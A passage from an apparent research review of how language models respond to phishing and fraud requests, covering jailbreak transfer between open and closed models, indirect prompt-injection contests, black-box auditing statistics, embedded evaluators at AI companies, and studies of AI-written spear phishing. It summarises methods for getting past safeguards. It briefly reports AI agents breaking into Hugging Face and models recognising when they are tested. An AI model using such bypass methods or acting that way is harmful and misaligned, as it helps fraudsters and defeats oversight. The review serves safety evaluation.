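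The choice of model affected the scores more than the wording, the type of fraud or the supposed skill of the criminal. When requests sounded harmless, the average predicted score ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B, a version retrained to remove its refusals. Across the two uncensored models, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. However, Mistral Medium, a closed model, scored highest on a separate scale for how much useful information a model gathered.

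Mai and colleagues also found that models were stricter about technical crime than about social manipulation. With openly malicious wording, the average score was 1.17 for identity theft, which involved more technical requests, compared with 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for impersonating a chief executive. All three scores are low, but their order fits the general difficulty with phishing, where the harmful text resembles ordinary correspondence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in long romance scams that lead to fake investments. Three widely used filters consistently failed to detect the conversations, probably because the requests behind them, such as befriending someone, looked harmless.

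### Open weights or the developer's choices?

If open weights were the main reason for high compliance, closed models should refuse more than open-weight ones in the same test. Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PhishGen*, offer one of the better checks, because they gave 14 models requests for fake login pages that imitated the same four companies. The researchers had reworded most of the requests to get past safeguards, and the models answered 96.8% of them. The refusals did not follow the open/closed line:

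| Model | Type | Share of requests with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 | Open-weight | 11% |
| Phi | Open-weight | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 5% |
| Gemini | Closed | 1% |
| Llama 4 | Open-weight | 0.1% |

Two open-weight models refused more often than GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Refusal rates also differed widely between models from the same developer, as with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, and Llama 3.2 and Llama 4. Ji and colleagues group Llama 4 with the commercial models, although its weights are available for download, so comparing only their category averages could lead to the wrong conclusion about open weights.

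The models' answers did not always match the request. GPT-5 mostly produced generic login pages, and fewer than one in ten named the company they were supposed to imitate, so its real compliance was much lower than 81%. The four uncensored models answered almost everything, but their pages were among the least convincing.

Evidence for an open/closed divide is stronger outside phishing. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten recent models on tasks involving software vulnerabilities. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a vulnerability, while the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, refused no more than ten requests each. But GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, refused only 41 of 430 requests to demonstrate a vulnerability, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company and generation, refused them all. The divide may also be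 narrower for phishing, because exploiting a vulnerability is a specialized task that companies can more easily target with dedicated safeguards.

Compliance with phishing requests varies more with developers' decisions about particular models and services than with whether a model is open or closed. Claude and GPT-5 were the most resistant models in the 2025 comparison, but Gemini and Grok, which are also closed, were less resistant. Among unmodified open-weight models, compliance ranged from a few percent to nearly 100%. The developer is only a rough guide to compliance, since Meta and OpenAI have each released models that differ widely.

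Commercial pressure may help explain why developers set different policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that "whoever has the least restrictive policies" has an advantage in attracting users. A model that refuses too much also frustrates customers with legitimate requests, such as for material to train staff to recognize phishing.

Open weights matter once someone alters the model. Llama 3.1 8B was the most resistant of the eight models that Mishra and colleagues ran, but an uncensored version of it gave the most usable help in the AI Security Institute's tests. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so comparing them doesn't reveal exactly how much the retraining changed, but it does show that the original model's refusal rate doesn't predict how altered copies will behave.

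These rates apply to the versions tested. Newer versions have replaced most of them, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1, and may behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to carry out tasks that involve fraud, but gives no figure. Newer versions are not always safer. On the API, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Fable 5, which scored 96.94%. Results for closed models lose much of their practical relevance when the company withdraws the tested version. Old open-weight models remain available, and anyone with a copy of Vicuna from 2023 can still run it unchanged.

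## Whether results on open-weight models carry over to closed ones

Researchers often test open-weight models first. A downloaded model leaves fewer unknowns than a closed service, nobody can close the tester's account, and the main expense is computing time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests models with jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. Its first full release leaves out closed models for two more reasons. A company's terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, and with open-weight models the testers can control who keeps a record of the test requests.

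Researchers hope that results on open-weight models also apply to closed ones. The strong version of this hope is that a request that gets past the refusals of a downloaded model will also get past those of ChatGPT or Claude. A more modest version is that both kinds of model are weak on the same subjects. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the strong version to future work, as the question of whether failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, predict failures of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4-class models.

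### Measuring transfer

In a transfer test, researchers alter a set of harmful requests until many of them work on a source model. They then send the same altered requests to a target model and count the successes. To calculate the success rate, some researchers divide by all the requests and others only by those that worked on the source. The second method usually gives a higher rate because it leaves out requests that failed on the source.

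Neither rate shows how much the alterations achieved, because the target might have answered some of the requests anyway. Researchers therefore need a no-attack baseline, the success rate of the original requests on the same target. In this invented example, a tester alters 100 requests, and 40 of the altered versions work on the source model:

| Successes on the target model | All 100 requests | The 40 that worked on the source |
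|---|---|---|
| Altered requests | 12 (12%) | 10 (25%) |
| Original requests (baseline) | 9 (9%) | 8 (20%) |
| Transferred effect | 3 points | 5 points |

A paper could report this result as 25% transfer, even though only three more requests succeeded than would have anyway. With 100 requests, a difference of three could also easily be due to chance.

Real baselines can be much higher than 9%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a large comparison of jailbreaks in which 31% to 52% of the unaltered requests succeeded on the first try, depending on the model. The baseline also needs the same number of tries as the attack. When they sent each unaltered request from that comparison to a Llama 2 model 50 times, 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the jailbreaks in the original comparison scored below 60% on Llama 2 with about as many tries, though a different judge graded them.

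Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on original and altered requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the original requests to 18.65% with the altered ones. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered requests, so the measured effect of a transferred attack can be negative. These models may have failed to interpret the altered text or detected it as a jailbreak, or the judge may have made different errors on it.

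Grading can distort transfer rates even more than ordinary compliance rates, because a confused model may neither refuse nor help. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured transfer between four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of attempts produced harmful content on a generation other than the one the attacks were made for. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, although most of those answers were harmless, which put transfer at 44% to 46% for Gemma 3 and 49% to 52% for Gemma 1.

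### Twenty models and 380 pairs

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) made the most systematic attempt to explain why jailbreaks transfer between models, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model served as the source for the other 19, giving 380 source-target pairs. They combined 313 harmful instructions with 33 known jailbreak methods to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in all. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

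The team defined the strength of an input on the source model as its average score over the ten answers. An input succeeded on the target if the best of its ten answers there scored at least 0.5. To measure how similar two models are, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and looked at their internal representations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly, and linked them to it. The similarity of two models is then

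similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

It is 1 if the two models group the prompts identically and 0 if they have no links in common.

Angell and colleagues then asked how well an input's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that an input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The prediction was never poor for pairs of very similar models, but ranged from poor to good for less similar pairs. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

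A correlation like this could arise because similar models tend to share a developer and its safety training. The team therefore made the source model more similar to the target in three pairs of models from different families. In all three pairs, inputs that worked well on the source then succeeded more often on the target. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity itself matters, but it comes from only three pairs.

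The study tested no closed models, and an outsider cannot calculate the similarity score for one because that requires its internal representations. None of the 20 models it tested had filters around them. The AUROC measures how well the source ranks the inputs, not how many of them succeed. It also subtracts no baseline, so an instruction that most models would answer anyway makes the prediction look better. The study therefore gives a plausible reason why transfer varies so much between pairs, but no rate that can be applied to GPT or Claude.

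### Tests on closed models

Tests that included closed models have reached conflicting results:

- *JailBound* (2026), which used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as its source, found the lowest transfer to Anthropic models (17.5% to 24.2%) and OpenAI models (29.5% to 36.3%), and intermediate transfer to Gemini.
- In a February 2026 experiment with models that accept images as well as text, the success rate was 26% on GPT-5, against a baseline of 24%, and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, against a baseline of 30%.
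- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that about three quarters of a set found on one open-weight model also worked on models from OpenAI and Google.

Different denominators may explain part of the disagreement. *ContextualJailbreak* measured transfer only on attacks that had already succeeded on the source model, which favors a high rate. Without a baseline, the February result of 26% on GPT-5 would have looked like moderate transfer. The rates in *JailBound* also don't separate open models from closed ones. Two open-weight Llama models, at 24.0% and 26.1%, had lower rates than any of the OpenAI models.

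Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. They ran a public competition and then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of those that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other direction, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

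Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple attacks are enough to beat a weakly guarded model, while attacks that beat a strongly guarded one exploit a weakness that many models share. If so, a successful attack on a weakly guarded open-weight model is poor evidence about the best-guarded closed models. Contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the transfer figures. Many attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so some apparent failures to transfer may come from attacks that were never reliable.

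This research provides only indirect evidence about phishing. The competition tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent, and the other studies used general sets of harmful requests.

### Filters, size and updates

If a request works on a downloaded model and fails on a closed service, the closed model may have better refusal training, or a filter may have stopped the request. *JailBound* mentions both explanations for its low rates on closed models but does not separate them. Results from an open-weight model run without a filter will therefore tend to overstate what gets through a well-filtered service. They may still be a fair guide to the closed model behind the filter, but an outside tester has no way to check.

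The open-weight models in these tests are also often much smaller than the leading closed ones. In the test by Maple and colleagues, the three models with up to 31 billion parameters gave about 21 points more unsafe answers under attack. The average increase across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero. Maple and colleagues call the difference tentative because they tested so few models.

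Other results suggest that size is only a rough guide. In *JailBound*, transfer to four Llama models was 50% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 26% for the 3-billion, 41% for the 8-billion and 24% for the 11-billion. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and the model's family and training seemed to matter more.

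A correct inference about a closed model can go out of date when the model is updated, and companies may not announce the update. In the Gemma study, attacks made for one generation seldom produced harmful content on another. They worked least often on the newest generation, Gemma 4, at 1.4% to 2.8%, but Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable of the four.

Much smaller changes can also alter which requests work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models that differed only in controlled ways. They looked at requests that one model answered without refusing at least nine times in ten, and checked how often another model did the same:

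| How the second model differed | Share of requests that were still reliable |
|---|---|
| Same base model, with the safety training repeated on the same data in a different order | 75.0% |
| New base model trained from scratch on the same data | 60.9% |
| New base model trained on different data | 58.7% |

Simply repeating the training made a quarter of the reliable requests unreliable, and starting again from scratch had nearly as much effect as changing the data. Overall vulnerability was more stable, since the tenth of requests that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often, in relative terms, on a model trained from scratch on the same data. An old test may therefore still indicate roughly how vulnerable a retrained model is, even when many of the individual requests no longer work. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the success measure counted any answer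 that wasn't a refusal, so the exact percentages may not hold for large commercial models.

### When plain requests are enough

The more modest hope, that open-weight and closed models share weak subjects, has some support. In *Unpredictable Safety*, five closed GPT and Claude models received the same direct requests as five open-weight models. Both groups complied most often on surveillance and scientific fraud, but at very different levels:

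| Subject | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Labor abuses | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0% |
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0% |

The open-weight results would have predicted fairly well where the closed models were weakest, but very poorly how often they complied. The averages also hide some overlap between the two groups. Llama 3.3, the most resistant open-weight model, complied with 16.0% of requests across all subjects, not far above the 12.6% for GPT-4.1, the least resistant closed model. The closed models ran inside GitHub's Copilot, which adds its own instructions and may add filters, so the gap reflects the product as well as the models. The subjects did not include phishing.

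Transfer matters less for phishing than for more heavily guarded subjects such as weapons. Heiding and Lermen found that plain requests often succeed on several models, and a fraudster who can get a usable email just by asking doesn't need a method developed on another model. Transfer also has less room to raise the success rate. If a model already fulfills 70 of 100 phishing requests, altering the requests can add at most 30 more successes, whereas on a subject where it refuses everything, any success must come from the alterations.

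Transfer could matter more for models that resist plain phishing requests well, such as Claude and GPT-5. Models from the same developers had the lowest transfer rates in *JailBound*, but the conflicting result in *ContextualJailbreak* is a reason not to assume that such models are safe from requests developed elsewhere. Testing the closed service directly avoids this problem because it needs no stand-in and measures the model and its filters together.

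## What limited queries and limited access hide

Sending phishing requests directly to a closed service tests the model and its filters together. However, the company sets the price, limits how many requests an account can send, writes the terms of use and can close the tester's account.

Price limits large tests more than small ones. Hazell's phishing emails cost at most a few cents each in 2023, so almost any researcher can afford a few hundred. For *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models without a hosting service and collected more than 7.1 million answers. A closed service charging one cent per answer would have cost them about $71,000. Their testing still wasn't free, because they needed powerful graphics processors and used two judge models to grade the answers.

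Rate limits slow testing. At 50 requests a day, a test of 3,000 requests takes two months, and the company may update the model before the test ends.

Account suspension can bias a test as well as cut it short. If a company closes a tester's account after a few openly fraudulent requests, the tester may already have answers to most of the innocent-looking ones. Models tend to fulfill those more often, so the measured compliance rate would be too high. If the company instead exempts a known researcher from suspension, the researcher can finish the test, but the test then leaves out a safeguard that would stop some fraudsters. A study should therefore report any suspension or exemption along with the compliance rate.

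A tester who runs downloaded weights faces no rate limits, suspensions or charges per request. The model's license may still restrict its use, but no company sees the requests.

### What a few hundred attempts can show

If a model complies with a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no compliant answer in 300 attempts can ask how high p could be before such a result became unlikely. With 5% as the threshold for "unlikely":

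(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper bound of 1.3% for the same result because it allows for error in both directions.

If a model complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one compliant answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 5% per attempt, the chance over 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

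| Compliance rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Twenty attempts will probably expose a model that complies 5% of the time but will probably miss one that complies 1% of the time. The odds in the table also apply to fraudsters, who may need only one good message, so a model that refuses 95% of attempts is a weak barrier to someone willing to try 20 times.

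Comparing two models takes more attempts than finding a single failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 5% and 10%, a tester needs about 430 independent attempts on each model, whereas Heiding and Lermen made 40.

However, attempts are often not independent. Suppose two services each comply with 5% of attempts on average. Every attempt at every request has a 5% chance of success on the first service, while the second always complies with one request in 20 and never with the rest. A tester who picks one request at random and sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one compliant answer from the first service, but only a 5% chance from the second. Sending 20 unrelated requests once each gives a 64% chance on both.

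When the wording of a request largely determines the answer, repeating requests adds less information than varying them. If a tester sends 30 requests ten times each, and each request always gets the same result, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 30. If none succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is then about 10% rather than 1%. Real models fall between this case and one where every attempt is independent, but the 2024 tests by Çetin and colleagues suggest that wording can matter a great deal.

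Attempts can depend on each other for other reasons. Within one conversation, the input for each new answer includes the model's earlier refusals. A company may treat an account more strictly after several suspicious requests, and an update halfway through a test affects every later answer. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating a request shows almost nothing new.

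### What a refusal leaves unexplained

Even with an unlimited budget, a tester may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Suppose two services each comply with 4% of phishing requests. In the first, the model refuses 60% of requests and a filter blocks 90% of the remaining answers. The second has no filter, and its model refuses 96% of requests. The two services look the same from outside. But if fraudsters find a kind of message that the filter misses, the first service will comply with 40% of requests for that kind of message, while the second will still comply with 4%.

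Some services report when a filter has blocked a request, so testers know that the filter, not the model, stopped it. Others return only a polite refusal. Casper and colleagues point out in a 2024 paper on audits that black-box access prevents auditors from studying filters separately from the rest of a system. Engineers usually trace a fault by testing components one at a time, which an outside tester cannot do.

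A tester may also be unable to tell an old version of a model from an updated one, even though an update can change how the model responds to sensitive questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent 100 such questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 became more cautious, directly answering 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 became less cautious, going from 2% to 8%.

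The comparison was possible because OpenAI had given those versions separate dated names. Many services label their versions less clearly. Abraham and Bucknall found gaps in version labeling at most of the companies they reviewed, and those gaps are better evidence than the comparison that a change can go unnoticed.

Testers can partly guard against model changes during a study by sending the same control requests at the start and end. A change as large as GPT-4's would show up with 100 control requests, but a fall from 10% to 5% would often go unnoticed. A stable rate also doesn't prove the model stayed the same, since an update could make it stricter on some requests and more lenient on others.

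Results can also differ between a model's API and its app or website. Researchers tend to use the API because a program can send the requests, while ordinary users are more likely to use the app or website. Çetin and colleagues and Anthropic both found differences between the two, but in opposite directions. An API result therefore does not reliably predict how the consumer product with the same model name will behave, and a tester cannot correct for the difference without knowing what the company added to each.

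The model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons outside tests of finished models are insufficient. A phishing request with an obviously invented victim and company might get a different answer from one with real details, and an evaluator who sees only the answer may not be able to tell why.

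### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their choice biases the result. An ordinary test set can miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to do well on those questions without fixing the underlying problem.

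Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without being able to read or modify its code. With full access to the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to check for dormant harmful abilities. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and deployed the system, including documentation, training data and internal test results. They accept that wider access could leak secrets, and propose secure research sites, legal agreements and interfaces that let auditors run experiments on the weights without copying them.

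In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. If a tester sends a request and receives a phishing email, the email is direct evidence of what the system does. Source code or training data is less conclusive, because someone still has to infer how the finished system will behave. Black-box tests also reveal no trade secrets, cost less than the alternatives and work on systems built in different ways, so auditors can repeat them after the developer changes the model.

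Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the emphasis of their papers suggests. Cen and Alur grant that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and that auditors often need more information. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, whereas Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

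The case for black-box testing is stronger for phishing than for many other risks. A fraudster who uses a closed service also sees only inputs and outputs, so a test through the same product measures roughly what the fraudster would get. Looking for dormant abilities is less useful, since it is already clear that current models can write a convincing email. The main gaps are in what testers can learn about the safeguards around the model, such as how much the filters block and whether the company would notice an account that sends hundreds of fraudulent requests. An auditor would learn more about these from the company's logs and staff than from the weights.

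Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. They compare this with the burden of proof in law. The choice of presumption can decide the outcome when the budget is small. Suppose a rule allows a compliance rate of at most 1%, and an auditor sends 300 independent requests, accepting a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption:

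| Compliant answers out of 300 | If the auditor presumes the service meets the limit | If the auditor presumes it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It passes | It passes |
| 1 to 6 | It passes | It fails |
| 7 or more | It fails | It fails |

For example, whether a service with five compliant answers passes depends on who has the burden of proof. More requests would narrow the range of results where this matters, which is a practical reason to give auditors larger budgets.

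### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Most phishing tests in the research literature come from academics and journalists who were not hired by any company. They have a weaker legal position than evaluators with a contract. Asking a model for a phishing email may break a company's terms of use whatever the reason, and the company may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal.

The US Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy gives testers some reassurance, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts. It also concerns research into security flaws, and it is debatable whether a chatbot writing scams on request counts as one.

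*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbor, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from account suspension. Companies would have to distinguish these researchers from fraudsters who falsely claim to be doing research, which is harder for phishing than for most subjects because both groups' requests can be identical.

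Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to data and systems, but its audit duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both rely on evaluators who have the developer's agreement, so neither does much for a journalist or academic who tests a chatbot without it.

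### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, some independent evaluators had much more than black-box access. They worked inside AI companies with access to systems, staff and documents, an arrangement Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment. In the first one, in March, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but they could not query the model involved.

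Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, later announced a longer arrangement, in which a METR team will have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

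Redactions can make an inside assessment harder to check than an outside one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee that this makes the work hard for others to verify. A black-box phishing test is much shallower, but other researchers can send the same requests, at least until the company changes the model.

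On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, each with a different subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that its developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment would test the company's monitoring.
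- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

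Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control, accepts no payment and can disclose which requests OpenAI turned down.

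Phishing and fraud are not the stated focus of any of these agreements. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to the company's own description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce's work on manipulation sounds closest to this topic, but it concerns how a model itself behaves rather than what a fraudster can get it to write.

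Anthropic's most relevant arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture. The work described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) includes red teaming and tests of the model's safeguards, which could cover phishing but may not.

Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators rests largely on dangers that arise inside a company before it releases a model, and Charnock and colleagues also concentrate on companies' internal use of AI. Phishing by customers happens after release, when outsiders can at least test the product. But embedded evaluators could answer questions that outsiders can't, by checking filter logs or finding out how often the company detects accounts that commit fraud. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover more areas later. For now, public knowledge about phishing depends mainly on black-box tests and on what companies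 choose to report.

### What offline tests leave out

Someone testing a downloaded model controls the whole setup, but it lacks whatever a host would add. Al Hasan and Biswas ran all their models at a temperature of zero, used each model's own chat format where one existed, and published their materials so others could repeat the work. They point out that public weights allow a reproducible, controlled test that API access to closed models does not.

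They used four public sets of prompts, none of them about phishing, to measure how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. Results from one of the sets, OR-Bench, show how little the first rate reveals about the second:

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
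| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A model that often refuses to write ordinary business emails could therefore still write fraudulent ones, though only a test on phishing could confirm this.

Even a test this large cannot rule out rare failures. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Falcon3 7B complied with 0.00% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, with an error margin of zero. The margins for other models imply that there were about 655 such requests, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on Falcon3 7B's true compliance rate at about 0.5%. Because the test used a temperature of zero, each request also had only one real chance to succeed, whereas a user with ordinary settings could try again and get a different answer.

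Even when a model's answers are reproducible, their grades may not be. On a set of prompts about hate speech, two judge models produced harmful compliance rates of 0.11% and 1.12% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their grades differed most on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, which are also hard to grade in phishing tests.

The biggest omission is the effect of the company hosting the model. DeepSeek-R1 7B's rate of 29.7% applies to the weights under one set of instructions. A company that offers the same model through an API might block many of those answers with a filter, or raise or lower the rate with its own system prompt. The offline phishing tests by Mishra and colleagues have the same limitation, so their rates may be too high for a fraudster who rents the model from a careful host. Researchers could estimate the effect of the host's safeguards by sending identical requests to a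 downloaded copy and a hosted service, as long as both run the same weights at the same precision.

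## How convincing the messages are

A compliance rate counts a clumsy phishing message the same as a persuasive one. To learn how well the messages work, researchers have let models talk to simulated victims, collected ratings of the text, and sent messages to real people to see who clicks. Simulations and ratings can cover many models cheaply. Experiments on real people take longer, and most have tested only one or two models.

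### Simulated victims

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested whether the company's Llama 3 models could carry on a phishing conversation. They had a language model invent victims, each with an occupation, interests and a cultural background. A judge model then played the victim, while the model under test tried to win its trust and talk it into a security mistake, such as installing malware. The team ran 250 of these conversations for each model.

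The team tested versions of Llama 3 without refusal training, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B kept their usual training, so any refusals would have lowered their scores but not Llama's.

The judge model graded every conversation, and four people graded ten per model without knowing which model they were reading. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), the human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. All three averages fall below 3, the score for a moderate ability to build rapport and somewhat convincing arguments.

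The judge model rated GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, highest, but its grades did not split cleanly between open and closed models. It rated the open-weight Qwen 2 close behind GPT-4 Turbo, and both as significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B and Mixtral. It also rated Llama 3 70B above the larger 405B version.

The judge's grades correlated strongly with the human ones (r = 0.89), so the two largely agreed on how persuasive a conversation looked. This doesn't show that a person would have fallen for it. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that a model playing a victim may not behave like a real victim. Newer models have replaced all those in the test, so it is now of interest mainly for its method.

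### Ratings of 18,000 messages

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared many more messages. The researchers had five models write 17,916 phishing emails personalized using the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and sent none of them. They compared these with 3,937 real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that collects phishing reports.

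A majority vote of three judge models determined whether each email had certain qualities, such as a credible sender. On a sample of 150 generated emails, the majority agreed with human annotators on 97.75% of the labels. The table shows the share of emails that had three of the qualities.

| Source of the emails | Type | Persuasive | Personalized | Credible sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 99.7% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
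| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 97.5% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | 98.6% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Open-weight | 96.3% | 85.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | Open-weight | 78.5% | 75.3% | 57.3% |
| Real phishing | | 32.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% |

The generated emails scored far higher than the real ones, but the comparison favors the generated emails. The real emails came from a database of emails that people had reported, so it probably lacks many of the most convincing ones. The team also meant to keep only spear phishing, which it defined as targeted and personalized. But the judges found only 8.6% of the real emails personalized, so much of the baseline was probably generic phishing. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the details from social media, not to the models' fluency.

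Among the five models, the closed ones were better at inventing a credible sender. Llama, an open model, often signed its emails with a generic pseudonym. But Gemma, which is also open and has only 7 billion parameters, came close to the closed models on persuasiveness.

The averages also depend on how selective each model was. The models could skip a person whose posts gave them too little to work with, and Gemini wrote 1,423 emails while Gemma wrote 5,045. Skipping difficult cases tends to raise a model's average, so some of the gap between open and closed models may reflect selectiveness rather than skill.

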